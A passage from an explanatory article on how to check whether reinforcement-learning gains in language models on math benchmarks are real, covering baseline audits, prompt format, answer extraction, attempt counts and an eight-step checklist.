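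The two Qwen models were also tested on GSM8K. Across four comparisons, training led to 11 to 68 newly answered questions, all of which the base model had solved within 200 attempts. The trained models also failed 6 to 24 questions that they had answered before training. Training was especially likely to make the models reliable on questions that the base model already solved in more than 35% of its attempts.

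Stopping at 200 attempts didn't cause the loss of reachable questions after DAPO training. Doubling the attempts on 150 of the questions left the share the trained model could reach at 85.3% and raised the base model's share from 95.3% to 96.0%.

The audit is weaker evidence against new abilities than it first appears. Qwen2.5-32B could already solve 96% of the 300 DART-Math questions, so training could have shown an expansion on only 12. OLMo had more room to improve, since it could not solve about 39 of 150 questions, yet the number it could solve still fell after training. But its most common answer was correct on only 2.7% of questions, compared with 12.7% for its default response, so many of its attempts may have produced no usable answer.

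The prompt format also mattered. Of the GSM8K questions that the base model could answer but didn't by default, the trained model answered 46.4% with its own prompt format and 19.2% with the base model's. On DART-Math, the figures were 28.2% and 14.1%. Half or more of the newly answered questions therefore depended on the format.

Some of the base scores also look low. In a separate part of their paper, Li and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.7% on GSM8K, while Du and colleagues got 74.8% from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with worked examples. A better prompt might shrink the default gains that Li and colleagues measured. It would probably also let the base model solve more questions, which would strengthen their main conclusion.

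### The order of checks

It makes sense to check the base score first because looking it up is quick and can expose a weak baseline. The next three checks are meant to find the cause. The remaining four help establish what the gain means and whether others can test it.

| Check | What to look for | When new computation is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Base score | A higher score for the same checkpoint on the same test in another source | Never |
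| 2. Prompt | Several prompts tried on the base model, including the bare question | If the paper tried only one |
| 3. Extractor | Where it looks for answers, and how often it finds one in each model's responses | To score saved outputs again |
| 4. Token limit | The share of each model's responses cut off before an answer | To count cut-off responses, or run the models with a higher limit |
| 5. Attempts | The same number for both models, with several runs on small tests | If either model had too few |
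| 6. Test-set age | A test newer than the checkpoint and the training problems | If the paper used only old tests |
| 7. Second model family | A similar gain from a different family that already has some success | If the paper trained only one |
| 8. Released outputs | Both models' full responses, and preferably the trained weights | Never, just to see whether they exist |

A reader can make a first pass through all eight checks with the paper, its code and other publications. If the outputs are available, the reader can count cut-off responses and apply a second extractor on an ordinary computer, without running either model again. Trying a new prompt, a higher token limit or more attempts requires generating new responses. Checking a second model family takes by far the most computation if the paper didn't include one, because the training has to be repeated.

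Base scores are comparable only if they come from the same test and use the same measure. MATH and MATH-500 are sometimes confused, and a pass@1 score can't be compared with a majority-vote score. Agreement between two sources is reassuring only if at least one of them used a good prompt.

A modest increase in the number of attempts can change the conclusion. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR scored 9.0 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but only 0.2 points higher with ten.

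The checks on test age and model family were especially useful for *Spurious Rewards*, because the gains from uninformative rewards mostly disappeared under both. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checking, still treats the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings. It also warns that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful.

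If the trained weights are available but there is only enough computing time for one new experiment, it is usually best to run both models with the prompt that produced the higher base score. The trained model should also have the option of using its original prompt. This directly tests the objection that the reviewers couldn't answer in 2025 and requires no new training.
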